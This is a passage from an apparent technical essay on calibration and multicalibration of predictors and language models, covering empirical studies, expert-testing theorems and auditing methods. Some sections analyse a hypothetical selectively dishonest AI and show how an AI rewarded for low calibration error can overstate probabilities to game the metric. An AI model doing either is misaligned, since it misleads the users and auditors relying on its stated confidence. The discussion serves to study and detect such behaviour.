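Calibration errors on particular groups of patients are common enough to matter. *Peeking into a black box* examines a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Its average predicted risk was 10.4%, but 11.6% of patients died. The model significantly underestimated the risk for patients insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, and slightly overestimated it for those on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. The average underestimate was larger on a second set of hospital records.

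*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applies multicalibration to models that predict emergency admissions. The algorithm defines groups by combinations of patient characteristics, such as Asian women, and divides each group into bands of predicted risk. Within each band, it corrects any gap between predicted and observed rates above one percentage point, unless the band contains less than 0.1% of the sample. Using both thresholds requires a lot of data. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error of the observed rate is one percentage point with 900 patients. A band at the 0.1% limit has that many patients only if the whole sample has 900,000.

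Group corrections can also improve how well a predictor ranks cases. Platt scaling cannot do this because it applies the same increasing function to every score, which leaves the order of the cases unchanged. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* studies models that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. These models can look calibrated overall but be miscalibrated for variants at certain kinds of position in a protein. Correcting for attributes of the position closed these calibration gaps and raised the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

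### Where language models are miscalibrated

Language models' calibration errors vary strongly with the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, and 79% of those answers were right. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. Except for the smallest model, they were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading comprehension.

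Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model outputs an estimate of the person's age at death and a probability that the estimate is within a given margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the correct probability. With a one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%. As the task became easier, they tended towards underconfidence.

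The five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The reasoning models' average confidence (53.5%) nearly matched their average probability of being right (54.2%), but their overconfidence still increased by about 1.7 points for every 10 points of added difficulty, compared with 7.3 points for the chat models. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may have smaller errors.

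Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, and it can arise without general overconfidence. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Multicalibration can correct this if difficulty is visible beforehand. The margin in LifeEval is part of the question, so an auditor can use it to define groups. "Questions the model got wrong" would not be a valid group, because it depends on the outcomes.

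Confidence estimates can also be too low when a question has several correct answers. One common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Out of 20 replies, six name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. All 18 are correct, but this method gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 30%.

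Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, with equal numbers of each kind. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Correct answers available | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% | 56.3% |
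| Confidence from agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% | 44.1% |
| Confidence the model states when asked again | 63.6% | 60.9% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 58.8% |

The last row shows errors cancelling in real data. Average confidence is within three points of average accuracy, but it is 15.6 points too high on questions with one correct answer and 7.3 points too low on questions with six. The agreement method's confidence is close to its accuracy on single-answer questions, the kind researchers usually test it on, but 26 points too low on questions with six answers. Agreement also dropped nearly three times as much for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and so alternate between them.

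*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration across languages by giving multiple-choice questions to eight families of models and using the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, with an ECE of 20.7% in English and 26.8% elsewhere. Qwen3 had a similar ECE in English (12.1%) and the other languages (13.7%), and Olmo3's was slightly higher in English.

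Accuracy alone doesn't predict these errors. Llama 3 answered 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly and had an ECE of 8.2%, while in Spanish it answered 52% correctly but had an ECE of 18.2%. An auditor therefore has to measure each language separately. Zhou and colleagues obtained better confidence estimates by reading probabilities from the model's earlier layers. They chose the layers and fitted a correction separately for each language. This method calibrates each language as a separate group, so errors in different subjects could still cancel out within a language.

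### Forming groups of questions

Tables about people already contain columns such as age and sex, but a question to a language model is plain text, so someone has to create features before applying multicalibration. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) introduced two ways to do this.

One way to form groups is to sort questions by meaning. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar questions, and a clustering program finds regions where many questions lie close together. No one has to name the topics in advance, but the clusters can still match recognisable subjects. When Fedorova and colleagues formed 39 overlapping groups from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, one group contained 62 of the 63 questions in high-school chemistry and 28 of the 31 in college chemistry.

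The other way is to ask a language model yes-or-no questions about the prompt, for example whether it requires high-school knowledge, involves mathematics or is ambiguous. Each question defines a group that people can easily understand. But this requires extra model calls for every prompt, which take time and money, and the groups are only as accurate as the model's answers. A question about whether a prompt has several correct answers might separate the cases in Wang and colleagues' table.

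Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For instance, one group contains the answers for which the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. Two answers to questions on the same topic can then fall into different groups.

In these experiments, the outcome "yes" means that the language model's answer was correct. A separate predictor estimates the probability of this, and multicalibration changes only that predictor, so the answers stay the same. Both teams computed a starting score by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer was true or false, and dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

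### Most of the early gain came from average calibration

Detommaso and colleagues tested four language models on six sets of questions. The table gives average Brier scores, with groups formed by clustering.

| | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Average calibration (binning) | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
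| Multiaccuracy | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| Standard patching | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Modified patching | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

The original scores did worse on all six sets than stating 50% for every answer, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25. Average calibration fixed most of the problem. Standard patching did worse than average calibration on every set because it overfitted to small groups of answers.

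The modified version reduces overfitting in three ways. It patches all answers above or below a given confidence instead of only those at one value, so each correction uses more data. It fits a curve to the confidence within that set, whereas standard patching shifts every value by the same amount. It stops when the score on held-out answers no longer improves or the next set is too small. With these changes, it slightly outperformed average calibration on most of the question sets. Multiaccuracy did about as well on the Brier score.

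On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, the calibrated predictors may have done little more than state the base rate. Four of the five methods correctly classified 77.8% of answers as right or wrong. If 77.8% of the answers belong to the more common class, a predictor that always states the base rate would score 0.778 × 0.222 = 0.173, the same as these four methods. Most likely, the original score and the clusters contained almost no information about which answers were right.

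Multicalibration made a larger difference within topics. Detommaso and colleagues used groups formed from yes-or-no questions and then measured the squared calibration error on 16 MMLU topics that the correction had not used as groups. Modified patching had the smallest error on ten of them. In medicine the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 25 points for the original scores, 23 after average calibration and 8 after modified patching. In religion, average calibration did better, with a gap of 18 points compared with 25. (These gaps are the square roots of the average errors they report.)

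### Groups based on written reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. They used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. A larger model from another family, Gemma4-31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it considered several plausible answers, corrected an earlier claim, checked a key step independently or left a contradiction unresolved.

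The earlier example of cancelling errors, in which an average confidence of 76.1% nearly matched an accuracy of 74.7%, comes from this experiment. The answers were about computer security, and Fedorova and colleagues had already calibrated the predictor on topics. The two parts differed in whether the written reasoning seriously considered more than one answer. When it did, 50.0% of the answers were correct, at an average confidence of 75.6%. Of the other answers, 90.6% were correct, at an average confidence of 76.4%.

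The second set contains only 53 answers, and the percentages imply that the first contains 34, of which 17 were right. The standard error of the 50.0% is therefore about nine points. The gap of almost 26 points is still hard to attribute to chance, but Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and most others will be less extreme.

The full results use 14,609 answers that were not used to fit the corrections. The table gives Brier scores, and the base-rate row is calculated from the share of correct answers.

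| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 83.3% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| Base rate for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Average calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
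| Gain from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On the two multiple-choice tests, average calibration was barely better than stating the base rate. The original scores had some information about which answers were right, but recalibrating them on all questions together recovered little of it, and using topic groups recovered more. Using both kinds of group gave the best score on all four tests, though the reasoning groups alone did nearly as well on every test except PopQA. The gain on PopQA is the least certain because its size, 0.005, is close to each score's standard error of about 0.004.

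Calibrating on the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, even when the correction ignored topic. One reason is that errors followed the same pattern across subjects. In the six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues examined, average calibration overrated answers with uncertain reasoning and underrated the others at the highest confidence levels, so a single correction for expressed uncertainty helped in all six.

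Analysing the reasoning with less compute also worked, though less well. When Qwen3-8B answered the ten questions about its own reasoning, the combined groups scored 0.121 on MMLU and 0.149 on MMLU-Pro, still better than topics alone. A program that only measured the length of the reasoning and counted phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" scored 0.118 and 0.148. Gemma4-31B's extra gain may come partly from its greater knowledge. It was given neither the correct answer nor the question separately, but a stronger model can sometimes recognise an error in the reasoning itself.

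The groups require only a stable statistical link between features of the written reasoning and the errors, so the reasoning does not have to faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also keep the calibrated scores out of training, so training does not reward the model for changing its reasoning to influence them.

They tried the same method on a safety task, in which Qwen3-8B judged whether replies to users were unsafe. Topic groups lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107. Adding the ten general reasoning questions lowered it only to 0.106. Five more questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning distinguished discussing a harmful activity from helping with it, lowered it to 0.102. The squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106, but this difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

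Adding groups can even make predictions worse on average. In one of Fedorova and colleagues' constructed examples, three equally common cases have true probabilities of 100%, 0% and 60%, and the predictor states 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two cases, patching changes the predictions to 100%, 0% and 20%. If the group of all cases is added, the largest violation is at the stated value of 20%, where the true probabilities average 80%. Patching it gives all three cases a prediction of 80%, which erases a useful distinction between them, and the procedure stops because the remaining error is within the example's loose tolerance.

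### Labels, new domains and small groups

For calibration, developers need a set of answers that have been marked right or wrong and that resemble the ones users will receive. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to prompts distributed like those in the calibration data, and not to prompts designed to cause errors.

Fedorova and colleagues calibrated on one set of questions and evaluated on another to test how much a mismatch between the two matters. The table gives the Brier scores on PopQA, where the original score was 0.382 and always predicting the base rate would give 0.166.

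| Calibrated on | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| PopQA itself | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Reasoning groups transferred better than topic groups, perhaps because signs of uncertainty mean much the same on any test, while one test's topics may not fit another's questions. Using both kinds of group was better than using topics alone in all 12 combinations of tests, and better than the original score in 11. The exception was calibrating on PopQA and evaluating on MMLU, which worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.269.

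However, even where a transferred correction improves on a poor original score, the result may not be good. Only one of the nine transferred predictors in the table did better on PopQA than predicting the base rate for every answer. With 100 labelled PopQA answers, a developer could estimate that rate to within about four percentage points and, by always predicting the estimate, expect a score of roughly 0.168. A small labelled sample from the new domain can therefore be more useful than a careful correction fitted on another domain.

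Imperfect labels can still be useful. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the outcome, on tables, images and online comments. Predictors trained on such labels were less well calibrated, so correcting them helped more, even when the correction also used weak labels. For language models, Fedorova and colleagues suggest that another model could label answers as right or wrong, but warn that its labels may differ from people's. If that model tends to mark confident-sounding answers as right, for example, the predictor will be calibrated to those labels instead of to the truth.

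Small groups remain difficult even with good labels. On PopQA, the squared calibration error in the worst topic was 0.436 after average calibration and 0.090 after calibration on topics. The second figure still means a typical gap of about 30 points between confidence and accuracy. Part of that error is noise, because the smallest topics have only about 40 test answers, spread over ten bands of confidence. Chance alone could produce a squared error of 0.02 to 0.04 in a topic that small. An auditor would need more answers on the worst topic to tell how much of the remaining error is real.

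The short answers in the tests of Qwen3-8B on factual questions are easy to label because each can be checked against an answer key. But a long answer may contain 20 claims, two of them false, and a computer program may work on most inputs and fail on a few. Before calibrating a predictor for such answers, a developer has to decide what its probability refers to, such as a single claim being true, the whole answer being correct, or a program passing a given set of tests. Each choice needs its own labels, and a predictor calibrated for whole answers could still be badly wrong about individual claims.

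## Can a forecaster that knows nothing pass?

Several calibrated predictors in these experiments did little better than giving every answer the base rate. Multicalibration limits this kind of empty answer. A predictor that states the same probability c for every case passes only if

m · |c − r| ≤ ε

for every group in the class, where m is the group's share of all cases, r is its rate of yes and ε is the tolerance. Any sizeable group with an unusual rate therefore exposes the predictor. At a tolerance of 0.005, a group with a tenth of the cases must have a rate within 5 points of c, so the rates of two such groups cannot differ by more than 10 points. The rate for the sensitive questions is 76 points away from the base-rate AI's 14%. A group that far from c escapes notice only if it contains less than about 0.7% of the cases.

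A predictor can still pass by using finer base rates, stating one average for each pattern of group membership and ignoring everything else about the case. How uninformative these answers are depends on the groups. For the 1,000 questions, the averages of the three groups are the same as the honest AI's answers. If the only groups were English and Spanish questions, two numbers would be enough to pass. In either case, the predictor needs a source for the averages, usually past outcomes.

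### Forecasting from past errors

Another kind of empty forecasting is possible when questions arrive one at a time and the forecaster learns each outcome before the next forecast. The forecaster needs no averages to start and simply offsets its past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a simple example in which the forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and states 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

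| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total before the forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the first question, this rule repeats the previous outcome. The sum of the forecasts is therefore within one of the sum of the outcomes, and after T questions the average bias is at most 1/T. But four of the six forecasts in the table are wrong. If the outcomes alternated between yes and no, starting with yes, every forecast would be wrong and the average bias would still approach zero.

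In Perdomo and Recht's most extreme case, the forecaster can succeed without looking at the outcomes. It must name a number each day, and the outcome must be at or below that number on 90% of days. It can name the highest possible value on nine days out of ten and a number below any possible outcome on the tenth.

Calibration is a stricter standard than average bias. With alternating outcomes, the rule in the table fails calibration completely, because the answer is no whenever the forecast is 1 and yes whenever it is 0.

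### Foster and Vohra's theorem

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster that knows nothing can also pass a calibration test. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* explains their method for a forecaster that may state only 25% or 75%. With such coarse forecasts, calibration requires that at most half of the questions given 25% turn out to be yes and that at least half of those given 75% do.

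The forecaster tracks two errors. The excess, e, is the amount by which the rate of yes at 25% exceeds one half, multiplied by the share of questions that received 25%. The deficit, d, is the amount by which the rate at 75% falls short of one half, multiplied by the share that received 75%. The forecaster then follows three rules:

- If d is zero or negative, state 75%.
- Otherwise, if e is zero or negative, state 25%.
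- If both are positive, state 25% with probability d/(d + e) and 75% with probability e/(d + e).

For example, if the excess is 0.02 and the deficit is 0.06, the forecaster states 25% three times out of four, because its record at 75% is worse.

These odds make the expected effects on the two errors cancel. Let E and D be the excess and deficit multiplied by the number of questions so far. If the next answer is yes, stating 25% raises E by ½ and stating 75% lowers D by ½. The expected change in E² + D² is

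E · D/(D + E) − D · E/(D + E) + ¼ = ¼

If the answer is no, the first two terms switch signs and cancel again. When only one error is positive, the forecaster avoids adding to it. The expected sum of the squared positive errors after T questions is at most T/4, so the average errors are typically no larger than 1/(2√T), which is 0.005 after 10,000 questions.

With finer forecasts, the same method gives a randomised rule for any precision short of perfection. On every possible sequence of outcomes, the rule is calibrated to that precision in the long run with probability 1. Pomatto concludes that a calibration test cannot distinguish an expert who knows the true probabilities from someone who knows nothing about them and only wants to pass.

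The forecaster has to randomise because the guarantee covers every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the forecaster's method. If the forecasts were deterministic, the adversary could predict each one and make the outcome yes whenever the forecast was below 50% and no otherwise. Every stated value would then be wrong by at least 50 points. If the forecaster randomises, the adversary has to fix the outcome without knowing which value the forecaster will state.

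A forecaster needs only a little randomness to pass. Perdomo and Recht show that deterministic forecasts can achieve smooth calibration, a weaker standard that pools errors at neighbouring values instead of treating each value separately. The forecaster can then round each forecast at random to a grid. For example, 88% becomes 90% with probability 0.6 and 85% with probability 0.4. The adversary may know the forecast will be close to 88%, but not which grid value it will be.

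### Harder tests

A forecaster that knows nothing can pass even when it must be calibrated on a long list of sets of days at once, such as odd days, prime-numbered days and days that follow exactly 40 days of rain. Dwork and colleagues regard this requirement, from Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), as the counterpart of multicalibration for sequences.

*Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) studies checking rules that use the record so far to decide which event to check next. For any countable list of these rules, Lehrer constructed a forecaster that passes all of them, whatever the outcomes. The list can include every rule that a computer could run, but then no computer can run the forecaster.

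Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003 that isn't limited to calibration tests. Suppose a test always reaches a verdict in finite time and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster that states the true probabilities. Then a forecaster that knows nothing can pass with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, on every sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities behind the outcomes. If the forecaster knew those probabilities, it could state them and pass at least 95% of the time. A minimax theorem shows that the order in which the two sides choose makes almost no difference, so some randomised strategy does nearly as well without knowing the probabilities.

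Pomatto gives an example of such a strategy for a test based on likelihood. The forecaster must state a probability for every possible sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes, and it passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 sequences at random, gives it probability zero, and raises the benchmark's probabilities for all the others so that the total is still one. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, so it passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

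Sandroni's theorem covers only tests that finish in finite time. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to every Borel test for forecasters that state probabilities one period at a time. Borel tests include any test that can be built from finite observations in a countable number of steps. Shmaya also proved that there are non-Borel tests that ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not construct one that an auditor could run. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys this research and points out that the forecaster needs to know only which test it will face.

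### A game against a bettor

The minimax proof doesn't tell the forecaster what to say. For a finite list of tests, Collina and colleagues describe a practical method. Each test a assigns a number between −1 and 1 to a case and a forecast, and its score is the average of

a(x, p) · (y − p)

where p is the forecast. If a is 1 for sensitive questions and 0 for all others, a positive score means that the forecasts for sensitive questions have been too low. The forecaster wants to keep every score close to zero or below.

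The forecaster plays against an imaginary bettor who profits from its failures. Before each question, the bettor divides a stake of one unit among the tests, putting more on those that have paid well so far. The forecaster sees the stakes and chooses a forecast that gives the bettor no expected profit, whatever the outcome.

Suppose the bettor puts weight 0.7 on "too low on sensitive questions" and 0.3 on "too high on all questions". If the next question is sensitive, the bettor wins 0.7(y − p) − 0.3(y − p) = 0.4(y − p), so the forecaster states 100% and the bettor cannot win. If the question isn't sensitive, the bettor wins −0.3(y − p), so the forecaster states 0%. When the tests also depend on the forecast itself, the forecaster may have to randomise.

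The bettor shifts the stakes using a standard method that guarantees average winnings close to those from betting on the best single test throughout. With N tests and T questions, the shortfall is at most about √(log N / T), which is about 0.008 for 1,000 tests and 100,000 questions, leaving out constants. The bettor's expected winnings are never above zero, so no test's average score can exceed this bound by much. Multicalibration on a finite list of groups is equivalent to passing a finite list of such tests, so the forecaster can achieve it on any sequence of outcomes.

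*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and others, 2016) sets a similar condition for probabilities assigned to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader using an efficient strategy be able to make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

### Defensive forecasting

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, a simpler way to choose forecasts. Perdomo and Recht's version needs a measure of how similar two cases and their forecasts are. For each probability p it could state on a new question, the forecaster adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors on similar questions with forecasts similar to p. This weighted sum is S(p). If S(1) is zero or positive, the forecaster states 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative,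 it states 0. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must cross zero between them, and the forecaster states the probability where it does.

If all questions and forecasts count as equally similar, this is essentially the running-total rule from the earlier table. With a more informative similarity measure, errors on medical questions mainly influence later forecasts on medical questions. The average error on any test built from the measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

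Perdomo and Recht show that the resulting forecasts satisfy a sequential form of outcome indistinguishability. Afterwards, anyone who uses only these tests can treat the outcomes as coin flips with the stated probabilities, even if an adversary chose every outcome. They call the method bookkeeping because the guarantee requires no assumption that the future resembles the past.

### Tests and distinguishers

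Dwork and colleagues point out that the tests in this research differ from the distinguishers in OI. A forecaster wants to pass a test as often as possible, but in OI it counts against a predictor if a distinguisher accepts its simulated outcomes more often than real ones.

The other difference is that OI compares simulated outcomes with those of the real world, while Sandroni's theorem compares the ignorant forecaster with a truthful one in the world where truthful forecasters pass least often. The theorem uses that world because a test is useful only if truthful forecasters usually pass it, whatever the true probabilities are. If they pass 95% of the time in that world and 99.9% of the time in the real one, the theorem guarantees the ignorant forecaster a pass rate of only about 95%.

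Switching from tests to distinguishers doesn't by itself defeat a forecaster that starts out knowing nothing. When distinguishers see only cases, outcomes and stated probabilities, OI is equivalent to multicalibration, which the forecaster can achieve one case at a time with the strategy from the game against the bettor. But it has to learn from the cases and outcomes it sees. For example, the distinguisher "sensitive and yes" accepts 9% of the real samples from the 1,000 questions. To match this rate, the forecaster must recognise sensitive questions and raise its forecasts for them as the outcomes come in.

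### Tests that ignorance cannot pass

Some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but they require the forecaster to give a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible course of events, instead of one probability at a time. Dekel and Feinberg constructed such tests in 2006. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed another, which rarely rejects the true probabilities, in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

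Pomatto illustrates the idea with observations of white and black swans. For each theory, the auditor picks a number n large enough that, according to the theory, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are white and a black one appears later. Such an n always exists because this probability shrinks to zero as n grows. The auditor rejects the theory if this event happens and accepts it otherwise, so the auditor rejects a true theory less than 5% of the time.

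An ignorant forecaster may choose at random from a finite list of theories, each with its own n. If a black swan appears after the number of white swans has reached the largest n, the auditor rejects every theory on the list. So for any strategy, there are sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

The published tests are stronger in that, for any ignorant strategy and any finite record, some continuation of the record makes the strategy certain to fail. However, those continuations may be very improbable. Pomatto suggests the test can still be useful if passing earns a reward and failing carries a penalty. An ignorant forecaster who judges each option by its worst case would then decline to take the test, while an expert would accept if the reward was large enough.

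*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that any test of this kind must use predictions conditional on data that nobody has seen when it rejects the forecaster. An auditor cannot run such a test if the forecaster states only the probability of the next outcome. An AI that answers one question at a time doesn't provide a complete theory. If its program is fixed, an auditor could query it about invented future records, but finding n for the swan test would require its forecasts for endless continuations.

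### Comparing rival forecasters

An auditor with two forecasters can run a much simpler test. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes cross-calibration, which requires each forecaster to be calibrated on every combination of forecasts that keeps recurring. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise, while the other gives 30% for the same periods. The observed rate in those periods cannot be both 40% and 30%, so at least one forecaster will fail.

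A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside this expert fails with probability 1 for all but a small set of true probability laws. "Small" is meant in a topological sense, so such laws need not be rare in practice. Feinberg and Stewart also give a stricter version of the test for when nobody knows the true probabilities. Except on a small set of outcome sequences, two forecasters have zero probability of both passing this version, but some true experts fail it too.

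Cross-calibration can reveal groups that the auditor hasn't thought of. For example, in the earlier comparison between the honest AI and the selectively dishonest one, the auditor could identify the sensitive questions using only the two sets of forecasts, without knowing what those questions had in common.

The forecasters in Feinberg and Stewart's test announce their forecasts simultaneously, so an ignorant one cannot copy the expert's current answer. The test also helps only when the forecasters disagree. Two AIs that learned the same mistake from the same data could state the same wrong probability, and cross-calibration would then reveal no more than ordinary calibration.

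### When tracking outcomes is learning

Another reply to the theorems is that a forecaster that passes demanding tests has learned something by the time it passes. The 1,000 questions show how much this depends on the groups. Suppose they arrive in random order and a forecaster repeats the previous outcome, as in the earlier table. If the rate of yes is r, two successive outcomes differ with probability about 2r(1 − r), so the forecaster's Brier score is about 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.241, twice the base-rate AI's score.

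Suppose the forecaster can recognise the three kinds of question and repeats the outcome of the last question of the same kind. Its score is about 0.18 on the sensitive questions, 0 on the easy ones and 0.5 on the toss-ups, or 0.068 overall. This is better than both the base-rate AI (0.120) and the selectively dishonest AI (0.106), even though the forecaster started with no knowledge of the answers. If it instead stated the running average of outcomes for each kind of question, its score would approach the honest AI's 0.034 as the record grew.

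Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove a general result of this kind. Their forecaster chooses its probabilities so that its errors have almost no correlation with any predictor in a class of simple ones, or with its own forecasts. These two conditions are enough to compete with any weighted combination q of the simple predictors, because

(y − p)² − (y − q)² ≤ 2(y − p)·q − 2(y − p)·p

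The left-hand side is how much the forecaster's squared error exceeds q's. On the right, the first condition keeps the average of the first term small, and the second condition does the same for the second term. So on every sequence, the forecaster's Brier score exceeds that of the best combination of limited size by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√T.

Noarov and Roth also show that if the forecaster keeps making large errors, no simple predictor does much better than chance when each question is weighted by the size of the forecaster's error on it. Persistent failure therefore shows that the simple predictors were of little use on the questions the forecaster got wrong. In experiments on four real sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, the method had the lowest Brier score on two and was close to the best on the others. It used one simple learner, while most of the competing methods combined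 100.

Perdomo and Recht add that forecasts with such guarantees are only as good as the predictors they compete with. Similarly, guarantees over groups are only as useful as the groups chosen. A user learns almost nothing about rain from forecasts that match the rates on odd and even days, but may learn a lot from forecasts that match them on days with falling air pressure.

### Answering without feedback

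The sequential methods stop working if the AI must answer every question before learning any outcome. An AI that knows nothing then can't guarantee even zero average bias. Let c be the average probability it states. If the correct answer to every question is yes, its average bias is 1 − c, and if every correct answer is no, its average bias is c. At least one of these is 50 percentage points or more. Randomising doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the expected value of c.

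The guarantees of Foster and Vohra, Lehrer, the game against the bettor and defensive forecasting therefore no longer hold. Sandroni's theorem doesn't require feedback, because its forecaster provides a complete theory in advance, including what it would predict after every possible record. The strategy for the ten-outcome likelihood test also works without feedback, but it requires a joint probability for the whole sequence. An AI that gives a separate probability for each question and sees no outcomes can use neither.

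Delayed feedback falls between immediate feedback and none. An AI that answers 1,000 questions each day and learns the outcomes overnight can't use them to correct its forecasts until the next day. Training also provides feedback, and an AI rewarded for calibration may learn to hedge.

An AI without feedback can still use past outcomes. Perdomo and Recht describe how to turn a sequential method into an ordinary predictor. The developer runs the method on a labelled sample and saves the forecasting rule from each round. For each new question, the predictor picks one of the saved rules at random. If the new questions come from the same population as the sample, the predictor's expected error on each test is no larger than the bound for the sequence. Within that population, the AI can pass by forecasting the past average for each group it can recognise, but nothing corrects those averages if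 the questions change.

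## What happens when an AI is rewarded for low calibration error?

Measuring a finished predictor's calibration error doesn't change its answers, but they do change when a developer trains an AI to lower that error, and honest probabilities don't always have the lowest measured error. Suppose an AI has given a 50% probability of yes for nine questions, and the correct answer was yes for six of them. For the next question, its honest and accurate probability of yes is 10%. The developer groups the questions by stated probability, takes the absolute difference between the number of yes answers and the sum of the stated probabilities in each group, and adds up the differences. The AI gets a higher reward for a lower total.

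The first nine questions produced 1.5 more yes answers than the 4.5 that the forecasts implied. If the AI honestly states 10% on the tenth, that imbalance remains and the new forecast adds an average of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the expected total is 1.68. If it states 50%, the new question is grouped with the first nine. The imbalance becomes 1 if the answer is no and 2 if it is yes, so the expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.10. The AI therefore lowers its expected total by overstating the chance by 40 percentage points. The Brier score gives the opposite ranking, with an expected squared error on the tenth question of 0.09 for the honest answer and 0.25 for the false one.

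The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that scoring calibration over a short run encourages forecasters to hedge. They can score better by stating the predictable frequency of a large class of cases than by using everything they know about the case at hand.

### Truthful calibration measures

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if forecasters who know the true probability of each next outcome minimise their expected error by reporting that probability. A weaker version allows the honest forecaster's expected error to exceed the lowest possible by a constant factor or a fixed amount.

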